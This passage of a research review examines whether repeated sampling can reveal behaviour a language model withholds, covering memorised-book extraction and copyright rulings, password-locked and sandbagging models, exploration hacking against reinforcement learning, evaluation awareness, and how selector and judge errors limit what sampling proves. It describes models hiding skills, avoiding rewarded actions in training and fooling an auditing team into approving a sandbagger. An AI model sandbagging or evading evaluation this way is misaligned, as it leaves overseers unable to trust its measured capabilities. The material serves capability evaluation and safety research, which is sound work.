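Popularity explains part of the difference between books. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, further trained the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 passages to make it recite books. How much it then reproduced of 32 other books under greedy decoding had a correlation of 0.5 with their number of Goodreads ratings. Popular books probably appear many times in the training data. Before the further training, this version had reproduced almost nothing of the nine books they tried. After training on only 500 passages, it reproduced *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* about as well as the original model, which had no instruction training. The instruction training had hidden the text without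 removing it, and showing this did not require repeated sampling.

### Do many attempts count as evidence?

In its copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times showed the court nearly exact copies of its articles that the companies' chatbots had produced. OpenAI answered in February 2024 that the newspaper had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get these results, and that nobody can obtain articles this way in ordinary use of ChatGPT (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit*, 2024). OpenAI also objected that the newspaper had fed the system parts of the articles themselves (Silicon Republic). The Times replied in March that the first few words or sentences of an article had been enough (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts*).

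Both sides could be right, because they are answering different questions. A long exact passage is strong evidence of memorisation even if it appears once in ten thousand draws, since chance would practically never produce it. Supplying the opening of an article does not weaken this evidence, as long as only the text after the opening counts. But a rare output is weak evidence of what ordinary readers receive, which matters if the complaint is that the chatbot replaces the newspaper. OpenAI's number would be more informative with a count of successes. One article from twenty thousand attempts would suggest that success is very rare, while a hundred articles would suggest a rate of about one in 200.

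American courts have so far seen little evidence that memorised text can be extracted from models. Two rulings in June 2025 held that training can be fair use within limits, and Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in both cases found no convincing evidence that the models could reproduce substantial parts of the plaintiffs' works.

A Munich court went further when GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI. It held that both the outputs and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies. By that reasoning, the number of attempts needed to retrieve the text should matter less, because the copy exists whether or not anyone retrieves it. The court did not have to decide how much the number of attempts matters, because simple prompts had produced the text. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in January 2026.

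The same court ruled for GEMA again on July 31, 2026, this time against Suno, an AI music company. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the judges heard research on extracting training data and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly. They concluded that a model contains a copy of a song if someone can extract the song from it. This conclusion contradicts an earlier British ruling in a case between the picture agency Getty and Stability AI.

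## Can sampling find a skill that a model hides on purpose?

Sampling works badly against a model that hides a skill by imitating a weaker model. A model that usually refuses can still answer in some samples, but a sandbagging model may imitate the weaker model in every sample, so a good answer is no more likely than it would be from the weaker model. Researchers have recovered skills hidden in this way, but mostly by training the model further, which users of a deployed system often cannot do.

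### What imitation does to the odds

Suppose a strong model can solve a problem with probability s per sample, and a weak model can solve it with probability w. If the strong model imitates the weak one perfectly, its single-sample success probability p is w instead of s. Its coverage then grows exactly as the weak model's would, so drawing more samples measures only the weak model's ability.

The formula for ideal safety training does not apply to a model trained to imitate a weak one. In that formula, the original model's distribution is a factor in the solution, so every answer keeps some of its original probability. Imitation training minimises the average of −ln P(y) over answers y that the weak model has written, and the best solution is the weak model's own distribution. That solution does not depend on the original model, so nothing guarantees that sampling can still find the original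 model's good answers.

Imperfect imitation does leave something to find. If the model slips into its full ability in a share ε of draws, then

p = (1 − ε)w + εs.

Suppose a model imitating a weaker one uses its full ability on 1% of draws (ε = 0.01) and answers correctly on 60% of those (s = 0.6). On a problem that the weak model never solves, each draw has a probability p = 0.006 of being correct, so 498 draws give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. On a problem that the weak model solves 5% of the time, p rises only from 0.05 to 0.0555. Even a tester who knew the weak model's rate exactly would need about 6,300 draws for that difference to reach two standard errors. Hidden ability is therefore easiest to notice on hard problems, provided the tester knows what the weak model can do.

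In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on a smaller model's answers until the two scored about the same on multiple-choice questions. The imitation did not fully hide Qwen's skill, as it still solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, compared with 15% for the smaller model. On another task, writing structured calls to software tools, its mistakes resembled the smaller model's much more closely. How well imitation hides a skill seems to depend partly on the form of the answer.

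### Building a model with a known secret

To test a method of recovering hidden skills, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models, called password-locked models. For programming, they trained Deepseek-7B-Coder on GPT-4's solutions to make a strong model. To make a weak model that would still attempt each problem, they trained the much smaller Pythia-1B to imitate the strong one. Finally, they trained another copy of Deepseek on answers from both. It learned to write the strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and the weak model's answers otherwise. Most prompts without the correct password contained a wrong password, which taught the model to respond only to the correct one.

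They did much the same for mathematics, for explaining errors in code and for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then tried to restore the skills without the password. Good demonstrations usually restored them easily. A single worked example was often enough for tasks with long answers, while MMLU took a few hundred. Because demonstrations supply good answers from outside the model, the closer parallel to sampling is a set of experiments in which the researchers had none and could only mark the model's own answers as right or wrong.

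### Rejection sampling that accumulates

The researchers' main method was expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems. The researchers kept the best 64 answers, breaking ties at random, and trained the model on them before the next round. A full run used 32,000 answers.

Expert iteration trains the model on its correct answers, and training on a correct answer to one problem can raise the chance of success on others. Ordinary rejection sampling also keeps the correct answers but doesn't change the model, so the next success takes just as long to find.

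An idealised example shows how fast this can go. Let p be 0.001 on every problem, and suppose that after each round the model's success rate equals the share of correct answers among the 64 it trained on. The first round has a 47% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If it produces one, p rises to 1/64, or about 1.6%. The next round then yields about ten correct answers, which raises p to 16%, and the round after that yields about 100, more than the 64 needed. But if p starts at one in a million, 32,000 draws have only a 3% chance of containing a success, so the process probably never starts. Real training is less efficient, but it also depends on an early lucky success.

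The results fit this explanation. Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at the test problems. It failed when the locked model produced tokens from a fixed random distribution unrelated to the problem. An iterated variant of direct preference optimization followed the same pattern. When Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the locked model on a few answers of middling quality, reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps, presumably because it started from a higher p.

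Selection may not explain all of the improvement. Training on the weak model's unselected answers also raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks, although none of those answers were better than what the locked model already wrote. Further training of almost any kind may weaken such a lock a little. The researchers judged this effect too small to explain their main results.

Expert iteration requires permission to train the model. Some providers sell fine-tuning, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that this is enough to start with. Someone who can only send prompts can sample and select outputs in the same way, but this doesn't raise p.

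### Harder locks and other keys

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal representations when the password is missing. The same defence had also reduced the success of varied-prompt sampling on Llama 3 8B. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, prompting could still recover the skill, for example with worked examples or the start of the answer. On programming problems, only further training worked. This may be because a prompt that only partly restores the skill is enough for a multiple-choice answer, which needs one correct token, but not for a program, which needs many in a row.

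Supplying the start of an answer matters here because it needs no training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses this technique in place of the password, since an evaluator who knew the password would not need to elicit anything. The technique recovers part of the suppressed skill. Supplying a few tokens had a similar effect on a refusing model, but users can only do this where the provider allows it.

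Hofstätter and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations. They found it ineffective, but that conclusion no longer holds in general. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a way of changing the activations that closed 99% and 94% of the gap on two locked models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, and 44% on a third. Like training, the method requires the model's weights.

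### An imitator that testers recommended for release

In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something. But in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which hid skills, and a blue team had to find out which models hid skills and on which tests.

Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The red team trained one of them, Cedar, to match the smaller model's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the tokens the smaller model chose. When given its password and asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without the password, it counted the trombones as one instrument, miscounted the rest, and answered 8. The real 8B model made the same kind of mistake and answered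 6.

Cedar is close to the worst case for plain resampling. It matches the small model's whole distribution, including the rare answers, so the tail where resampling might find the hidden skill is approximately the small model's tail. Taylor and colleagues have released the models, so anyone could measure how close the match is by drawing thousands of answers to problems that the 8B model almost never solves.

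In its first 160 hours of work, the blue team could read transcripts, vary the prompts and inspect internal activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was suspicious of all three honest models and wrote that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only one fit for deployment. Prompting misled the team most, because sixteen system prompts, some of them irrelevant passages such as Bible verses, raised the scores of honest models about as much as those of sandbaggers. Cedar improved less than some honest models.

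With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly. It now identified Cedar as a sandbagger, because training on a single correct demonstration of a test had brought out its hidden skills. The team also cleared one honest model, but it withdrew its correct suspicion of Oak, the other sandbagger, which underperformed only on hacking exercises. The researchers confirmed after the game that the same training would have exposed Oak, but the team had run out of time.

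One demonstration restored every hidden skill but did not reliably identify which models were hiding one. It also raised an honest model's score on a hard science test by 10 percentage points. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking exercises, although its password added only 13, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of how much a model had been holding back. This matters less for finding out what a model can do than for finding out whether it was sandbagging.

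The two passwords also differ in whether varied-prompt sampling could find them. Cedar's was a string of reserved tokens that never appears in ordinary text, so random rewording would not produce it. Oak's was the indentation of the tool descriptions in its prompt. Oak underperformed with the usual four spaces but not with two, so a tester who randomly changed the formatting could have found the password by accident.

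### Models trained to avoid lucky draws

Expert iteration works when a locked model occasionally does well by chance. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to prevent this. Exploration hacking is their term for a model strategically avoiding certain actions during reinforcement learning so that training cannot reward them.

They tried to recover the skills with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to favor those that score above the group's average. If all the scores are equal, the model learns nothing from them. With right-or-wrong scoring and a success rate of p = 0.001 per answer, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight would contain a correct answer.

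The experiments used Qwen3-14B, an open model, on three benchmarks. KernelBench tests writing code for graphics processors, BigCodeBench tests general programming, and WMDP-Bio is the biology part of WMDP, the benchmark used in the unlearning experiments.

| Task | How the model withheld its skill | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Instructions to underperform | Normal performance within 100 steps |
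| KernelBench | Training to underperform | Still well below normal after 500 steps |
| WMDP-Bio | Choosing a wrong answer | Accuracy rose from 25% to over 50% |
| WMDP-Bio | Always choosing the shortest answer | No improvement |
| BigCodeBench | 40 steps of training to write faulty code | Two to three times the initial score |
| BigCodeBench | 180 steps of the same training | Training score stayed flat |
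| WMDP-Bio with a search tool | Useless searches when the prompt had an evaluation tag | Accuracy fell with the tag and rose without it |

The contrast between the two simple WMDP-Bio strategies is the most useful result for sampling. A model trying to give any wrong answer has three to choose from and sometimes gives the right one instead. If the model always picks the shortest option, it answers a given question the same way in every draw, so its p on that question is either 0 or 1, much as under greedy decoding. Jang and colleagues found that this second strategy resisted training better even when the model followed it less reliably (80% of the time).

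Their explanation is that a fixed rule makes the scores within a group more alike. This is most plausible if the lapses clustered on particular questions. If the model had instead broken the rule independently in one out of five draws, 83% of groups of eight draws would have contained at least one lapse.

A model's outputs can vary and still hide its skill. On BigCodeBench, the locked model's programs resembled each other less than the original model's did, yet they kept failing. Resisting training was still harder on tasks with many test cases than on multiple-choice questions, because training can reward faulty programs that pass more tests than others.

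Supervised training on good examples overcame all of these obstacles because it does not require the model to find a good answer itself. With the search tool, accuracy on tagged questions rose from 80% to 98% in ten steps. On BigCodeBench, Jang and colleagues trained on quality-filtered solutions from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model that was not withholding its skills, and even the strongly locked model recovered within about 100 steps. Someone with training access can therefore sample from a weaker but trustworthy model and use its best answers to unlock a stronger one.

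### When every draw shares one belief

A language model can hide a skill across many samples without any memory of its other answers, because every sample starts from the same prompt. If that prompt looks like a test, the model can recognize this separately in each sample.

Suppose a tester has a large stock of prompts. Nine out of ten look like tests, and the model never shows its skill on those. It shows the skill half the time on the rest. The average p is 0.05, so the usual formula gives a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 draws. That is correct if each draw uses a new prompt from the stock. If all 100 draws use one randomly chosen prompt, the chance cannot exceed 10%, because p is zero on nine out of ten prompts.

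This is another reason to prefer new prompts to repeats, but here the changes must remove whatever makes the request look like a test. A four-option question about viruses still looks like an exam question with random misspellings in it. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that contexts written to strengthen a model's impression that it was being evaluated made it underperform more, and recommends testing across a range of settings instead of one.

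Sampling is more likely to find the hidden skill if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because whether it concludes that it is being tested can then vary between draws. If it reaches that conclusion in 99 of 100 draws and otherwise shows the skill half the time, the chance p that a single draw shows the skill is 0.005, and 598 draws give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* describes when a model could withhold something in every sample. Its example is a model that wants to hide an undiscovered flaw it knows of in Linux. If the model can reliably decide to hide the flaw before writing anything, it will never mention it, however often anyone asks. This is easy when the model already knows which action would succeed and that action is so unlike the alternatives that nobody would produce it by accident. Random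 sampling has a better chance of finding a good answer when good and bad answers are similar, or when the model is unsure which is which.

Temperature adds randomness only when the model chooses a token, after it has computed the scores. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) instead added random noise to the model's weights, which can disturb the computation that makes the model withhold a skill. This considerably improved the performance of some sandbagging models. Jang and colleagues saw a similar improvement on BigCodeBench, but larger amounts of noise destroyed the skill. Taylor and colleagues got more ambiguous results from a related method that disturbs the activations.

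### What consistent avoidance gives away

A model that hides its skill on multiple-choice questions can reveal it by answering wrong too consistently. Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer at a set fraction of their ability. Both scored about 97% normally and stayed above 90% when asked for 60%. Asked for 40%, they fell to 22% and 13%, and at still lower targets both scored 1.2%. Guessing among four options gives about 25%, so a model that scores 1.2% must be identifying the right answers and avoiding them.

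Repeated sampling could in principle reveal an answer that a model avoids on purpose. If the model spreads its draws over three options and never picks the fourth, the fourth is probably the answer. Random guessing among four options would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing a particular option in all 50 of 50 draws. But a model may also avoid an option because it is implausible, so a tester would first have to check the pattern on questions with known answers.

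This trick fails if the model follows a fixed rule, such as always choosing the shortest option, or prefers certain positions. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for below-chance scores in small models told to underperform, an idea borrowed from psychological tests for faked memory loss, but found a bias towards certain positions instead. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), the small model Llama-3-8B chose option E or F in 58% of its answers. Such a model may be ignoring the question, and if so, its samples contain no information about what it knows.

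A subtler sandbagger would aim for an unremarkable score. Independent draws do not by themselves prevent this. The post *Simple distribution approximation* describes an early experiment that gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same request 100 times, with the instruction that a set percentage of all the answers should be A. The models came close to that percentage without any memory of their other answers, but they were worse at producing a requested error rate in simple sums. The results for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that setting an exact error rate by instruction is still difficult. Training works far better, and the imitator that Gan and colleagues built came within 1.9 points of its targets on average.

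### Are these models like real sandbaggers?

Every locked model in these experiments was deliberately trained to underperform. If a model began to sandbag on its own, its hidden skills could be easier or harder to recover by sampling.

A skill that a model hides on purpose is probably harder to recover than one that researchers have locked behind a password. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behaviour directly, which may make it easier to recover than a skill the model would have to work out. Their weak models had also learned to imitate the strong one, so expert iteration had some successes to find. In a small artificial task, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it later. In a post about the password experiments, Roger and Greenblatt add that a scheming model might influence how it generalises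 from the training meant to unlock it. They think there is a reasonable chance that their reinforcement learning results are considerably too optimistic for such a model.

However, Cedar had a weaker model's exact probabilities to copy. A natural sandbagger would have to invent believable mistakes in every draw, and current models do not seem to do that consistently. Jang and colleagues gave twelve leading models files from which the models could learn that they were in training and how their scores would affect what happened to them. The models deliberately underperformed to influence the training in 18% to 23% of runs, depending on how much the files revealed. Many models reasoned about the situation and then answered normally. The models varied a good deal, so the average does not rule out one that withholds almost every time, but repeated sampling can expose a model that underperforms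 in only some of its draws.

Cedar is probably a harder case for plain sampling than a current model that decides for itself to underperform. The training results don't support the same conclusion. One demonstration was enough for Cedar and Oak, but nobody had trained either model to resist it.

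## How do we know the model, and not the selector, supplied the answer?

A program that types at random will eventually produce any text, including the answer to a dangerous question. One might therefore object that a model whose thousandth answer is correct has done no more than this program, and that whoever recognised the answer as correct effectively supplied it.

Random typing is far too slow to explain such an answer, as the example of UNIFORM showed. Woodcock and Falletta (2024), in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, calculated that a chimpanzee hitting one of 30 keys at random would need about 10^15,155 keystrokes to type a children's book of 1,800 words. But a fluent language model that has not learned the subject might still write a thousand plausible pages, and the selector might pick out the one that happens to be true.

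### How much choosing can add

A selector that keeps or discards whole answers contributes only the choice of which of the N answers to keep. That choice carries at most log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing among 1,000 draws adds at most about 10 bits, and choosing among a million adds at most 20. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Probe with Participation Trophies* for choosing among N trained versions of a model, but nothing in the proof is specific to training. They point out that the bound doesn't cover earlier choices made with knowledge of the right answers. A tester who tried twenty prompts and reported only the best one has to count those attempts too.

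The bound can also be expressed as a shift in the output distribution. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence between best-of-N and a single draw is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. Earlier papers had used this expression as the exact value. For N = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. For rejection sampling the shift is exactly log₂(1/p) bits, because every passing answer becomes 1/p times as likely. Recovering a behaviour with p = 0.001 therefore takes about 10 bits of selection, regardless of how many draws it needs.

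A page of 500 words has about 2,850 characters. If English is so predictable that each character carries only one bit of information, and 10^24 different pages would count as correct, then producing a correct one takes about 2,770 bits. A selector choosing among 1,000 samples can supply about 10 of those bits.

Most of those bits are ordinary English, though, which any language model can produce even if it lacks the answer. The relevant count is the number of bits that separate a correct page from a fluent wrong one. If correctness depends on ten independent details, and a model that is guessing gets each right half the time, it writes a fully correct page on average once in 1,024 draws. A perfect selector with 1,000 draws then has a 62% chance of finding one. With thirty such details, that chance falls to about one in a million. So the bound answers the objection for long answers with many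 specific details, but not for a page that depends on a few lucky choices. Mao and colleagues similarly warn that a single bit can be enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

The selector must also judge whole answers. If somebody keeps each correct keystroke and discards the wrong ones, the random typist finishes the children's book in about 308,000 keystrokes, but the selector has in effect written it. Each choice adds bits, so selecting sentence by sentence can add a lot of information to a text. Ahmed and colleagues selected only the opening of the *Harry Potter* text they extracted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Choosing among 258 attempts adds 8 bits, and reporting the most productive run may add a few more, so the book came from the model.

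### Where guessing is enough

The objection holds for short answers. On a four-option question, eight random guesses include the right option with probability 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%. The right option is worth only two bits, and choosing among eight draws can supply three. (This is why leak@k on multiple-choice questions says little about what a model remembers.)

Questions without printed options can be just as easy to guess. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose correct answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 draws per problem, its coverage reached 100%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a rubric that treats guessing as a minor flaw if it succeeds less than about 10% of the time. That threshold is sensible for one attempt, but a guesser who is right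 9% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) measured how far guessing could explain the published gains from repeated sampling. They reused the samples that Brown and colleagues had drawn for 128 competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. Their baseline ignores the problem and lists the k most common answers in the benchmark's training set. At k = 1,000, this list contained the right answer to 73% of the problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% with 1,000 samples, and 10 of its samples followed by 990 answers from the list reached 91%. All the Pythia models did worse than the list, even though Brown and colleagues had found that one of them, Pythia-160M, rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000.

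The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, since a list never repeats an answer and a model often does. But the models' reasoning supports the same conclusion. Yona and colleagues read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B reached the correct answer, and the reasoning was wrong in nine. Brown and colleagues had earlier graded 105 correct solutions that the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to easier, school-level problems, and found valid reasoning in over 90%. When a solution shows its steps, reading them is a good way to judge whether the model solved the problem or guessed the answer.

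### The baseline a claim needs

To show that sampling recovered a capability, evaluators need to compare the model with a source that lacks it, using the same number of samples and the same selector. For questions with few possible answers, that source can be a list of common answers. For an unlearned model, it should be a model that never saw the facts, and for a model suspected of sandbagging, it should be the weak model it may be imitating. Using the same selector ensures that the baseline includes the selector's mistakes as well as lucky guesses.

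Yona and colleagues express the result as (C − G)/(1 − G), where C is the model's coverage and G is the guessing baseline's. This is the model's gain over guessing as a share of the problems that guessing misses. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 1,000 draws, it is (0.97 − 0.73)/0.27, or 89%. A negative value means the model did worse than guessing.

Dragoi and colleagues prefer a measure of reliability, Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the draws are correct. On a harder version of the probability problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored well at thresholds below 1% but far worse at 2.5%. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) also requires repeated success, and calculates that a random guesser gets a five-option question right ten times out of ten about once in ten million. Both are good tests of whether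 a model is dependable, but they don't suit a withheld behaviour, which is rare by design and would fail any reasonable threshold even where guessing could not explain it.

### When the selector is wrong

So far we have assumed that the selector makes no mistakes. Now suppose 0.1% of draws succeed, and the selector accepts every success but also 1% of failures. Out of 100,000 draws, it accepts 100 successes and 999 failures, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are successes. The table shows how this share depends on the selector's error rate.

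| Share of failures wrongly accepted | Real share of accepted answers, p = 0.001 | Real share of accepted answers, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 99% |

Drawing more answers does not help. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a correct answer when one picks at random among the accepted ones:

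(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here a is the probability that a draw is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted. As N grows, the chance of selecting a correct answer rises towards a limit of a/s. In the example it is 6.1% after 100 draws and 9.1% after 1,000, and a million draws would not raise it further. For most accepted answers to be correct, the selector's false-acceptance rate has to be lower than p, which is hard to achieve when p is one in a thousand.

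A selector that wrongly rejects good answers does less damage. If it never accepts a bad one, its rejections only cost extra draws.

Brown and colleagues' best-known result depended on having such a test, or something close to it. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 2024 model, real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, and counted a bug as fixed if the new code passed the benchmark's own tests. With one attempt, the model fixed 15.9% of the bugs. With 250 attempts, at least one attempt succeeded on 56%, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. For 11.3% of the problems, the same code could pass the tests on one run and fail on another, but leaving those problems out hardly changed the results.

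Without automatic tests, the researchers could not use most of the gain. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. To choose one answer without the answer key, they used a majority vote, a reward model's score, or a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Part of the 98.44% was presumably guessing, as Yona and colleagues' list suggests. Majority voting also cannot recover a withheld behaviour, because an answer that appears once in a thousand samples cannot win a vote.

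Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied tests that sometimes accept wrong code. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and drew at least 200 programs per task from most of their models. They kept the programs that passed HumanEval's original tests, then checked these against a much larger set of tests. Weaker models had more wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. If a strong model is right on its first attempt more often than a weak model's passing programs are right, the weak model cannot match it by resampling, however many samples are drawn. Several of the models they tested could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

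Stroebl and colleagues also scored the results, giving 1 point for a correct program, subtracting a fixed number of points for an incorrect one that passed the tests, and giving zero for finding nothing. Even if computing cost nothing, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero when the model was weak and the penalty large. The tasks that still have no passing program after many attempts are mostly hard ones, where a program that does pass is more likely to be wrong.

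The same effect should make late successes suspect in any experiment of this kind. Suppose that half of the requests have p = 0.1, the other half can never succeed, and the selector wrongly accepts 1% of failures. An answer accepted on the first draw is real 84% of the time, but one accepted on the 51st draw, after 50 rejections, is real only 5% of the time. Human review of flagged answers, as in Hughes and colleagues' experiments, therefore matters most for the requests that took the most draws.

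These models are old, and newer models do not necessarily make selection easier. Iyengar found that wrong programs from more capable models were more likely to pass HumanEval's original tests. The share that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, because strong models write fewer wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, then at those pass rates about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. But if a strong model withholds a skill and fails on nearly every draw, its many wrong answers could also be very convincing.

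### Selecting without an answer key

When no test exists, the obvious remedy is to use another AI model as the judge. Iyengar analysed published verdicts by eight AI judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, another selection of competition problems, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of the correct answers but also 50.7% of the wrong ones. If 0.1% of answers showed the real behaviour (p = 0.001), a judge with these error rates would raise that share to only about 0.18% among the answers it kept.

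Combining judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Two independent checks that each pass 1% of failures would together pass 0.01%, which would raise the real share in the earlier example from 9% to 91%. But a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised the acceptance rate to 53.4% for wrong answers and 95.5% for correct ones, so selection hardly improved. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, extra verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates per question.

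Iyengar gives the exact condition for this difference. With many candidates, extra votes make the selected answer less reliable if they multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. *Odds Law* (2026) states a more general limit, that verifiers working from the same evidence cannot together beat the best possible decision on that evidence. This limit applies to eight judges reading the same solution, but a judge that runs the code or looks up a source has new evidence.

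A judge may also find it easier to check parts of an answer than the whole. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) drew 16 answers to each of thousands of questions about medical images and had a larger model check individual claims, such as whether a particular finding is visible. In an idealised case with 64 candidates that differ in six yes-or-no claims, six checks identify the right one, whereas checking whole candidates takes 60 attempts to exceed a 95% chance. In practice, the method correctly answered some questions that majority voting got wrong, but the gains were not universal. It could not help when no candidate was right, and 61.5% to 82.1% of questions, depending on the dataset, had a correct answer among the 16.

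### Who is able to select

For misuse, these limits favour people who have an accurate test that is easy to run. Someone who wants a program to do a particular thing can run each candidate, and someone who wants to open a locked file can try each password. These tests almost never accept a wrong answer, so even a very small p is useful to them. They don't need to know whether the model or luck supplied the answer, but anyone judging how dangerous the model is does. For example, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes will find the right one without a model, so a model adds to that risk only if its guesses find it in fewer tries.

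Someone who can neither judge nor test an answer cannot select it. If one sample in 1,000 is correct (p = 0.001), someone who wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers will accept about eleven candidates for every correct one. If testing a candidate takes a second, the false ones are a minor problem and the test becomes the selector. But if each test takes weeks or is dangerous, testing them all may be prohibitive.

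This protection is much weaker for ordinary refusals than the arithmetic implies, because anyone can tell a refusal from an answer. If a model answers one request in a thousand, and 90% of those answers are correct, a person with no expertise can discard the refusals and be left with a correct answer nine times out of ten. The person needs expertise when wrong answers look like correct ones, as they do when the model is sandbagging, when facts have supposedly been erased from it, or when it is bad at the task anyway.

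Stronger AI judges will probably weaken the limit in mathematics and programming first. Brown and colleagues suggest translating informal mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If a judge could translate accurately, an exact test would replace its opinion. Iyengar's figures tell us little about current judges because the candidates came from an older model. They do show that adding more judges does little to make up for poor ones, and that someone has to measure a judge's error rate again whenever the model it judges changes.

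For questions about the physical world, the obstacle to picking the correct answer is often missing evidence, and a more intelligent judge reading the same text can only partly make up for that. A judge that knows the subject well enough to pick the one correct procedure out of a thousand may also be able to write it. In that case, access to the judge is as much of a risk as sampling from the other model.

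## How can a rare behaviour be measured before anyone has seen it?

If a tester sends a model the same request 1,000 times and never sees a certain behaviour, it may still appear about 30 times in the next 10,000 answers. Ruling this out by drawing more answers soon takes too many to be practical. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to calculate or extrapolate the probability of behaviours too rare for an ordinary test to find.

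### What a clean test proves

It takes about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears in a single sample with probability p. So if p is 3/n, the chance of seeing no successes in n draws is only about 5%. For any larger p the chance is smaller, so a tester who sees no successes in n draws can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n. After 1,000 draws with no successes, the limit is 0.003. If p were that high, the chance that another 10,000 draws would all miss the behaviour would be about one in 11 trillion.

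The limit is an upper bound on p, not an estimate of it, and p may well be zero. Lowering the limit takes many draws. To be 95% confident that N future draws have at most a 5% chance of showing the behaviour, a tester needs about 58N draws without it, or about 58 million for a company that expects a million such requests.

What the limit means also depends on how the tester spreads the draws across requests. If 100 different requests get ten clean draws each, the limit of 0.003 applies to their average p, and any single request could still have a p of 0.26. Even if every request gets 1,000 clean draws, 3/n is too low to hold for all of them at once, because each of the 100 limits has its own chance of being wrong. For 95% confidence in all 100 together, the limit must be about 7.6/n. If the selector misses half of the real successes, each of these limits doubles.

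### Estimating coverage from a few successes

When some draws do succeed, the usual formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex and the HumanEval tasks. If c of n draws succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in k draws is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

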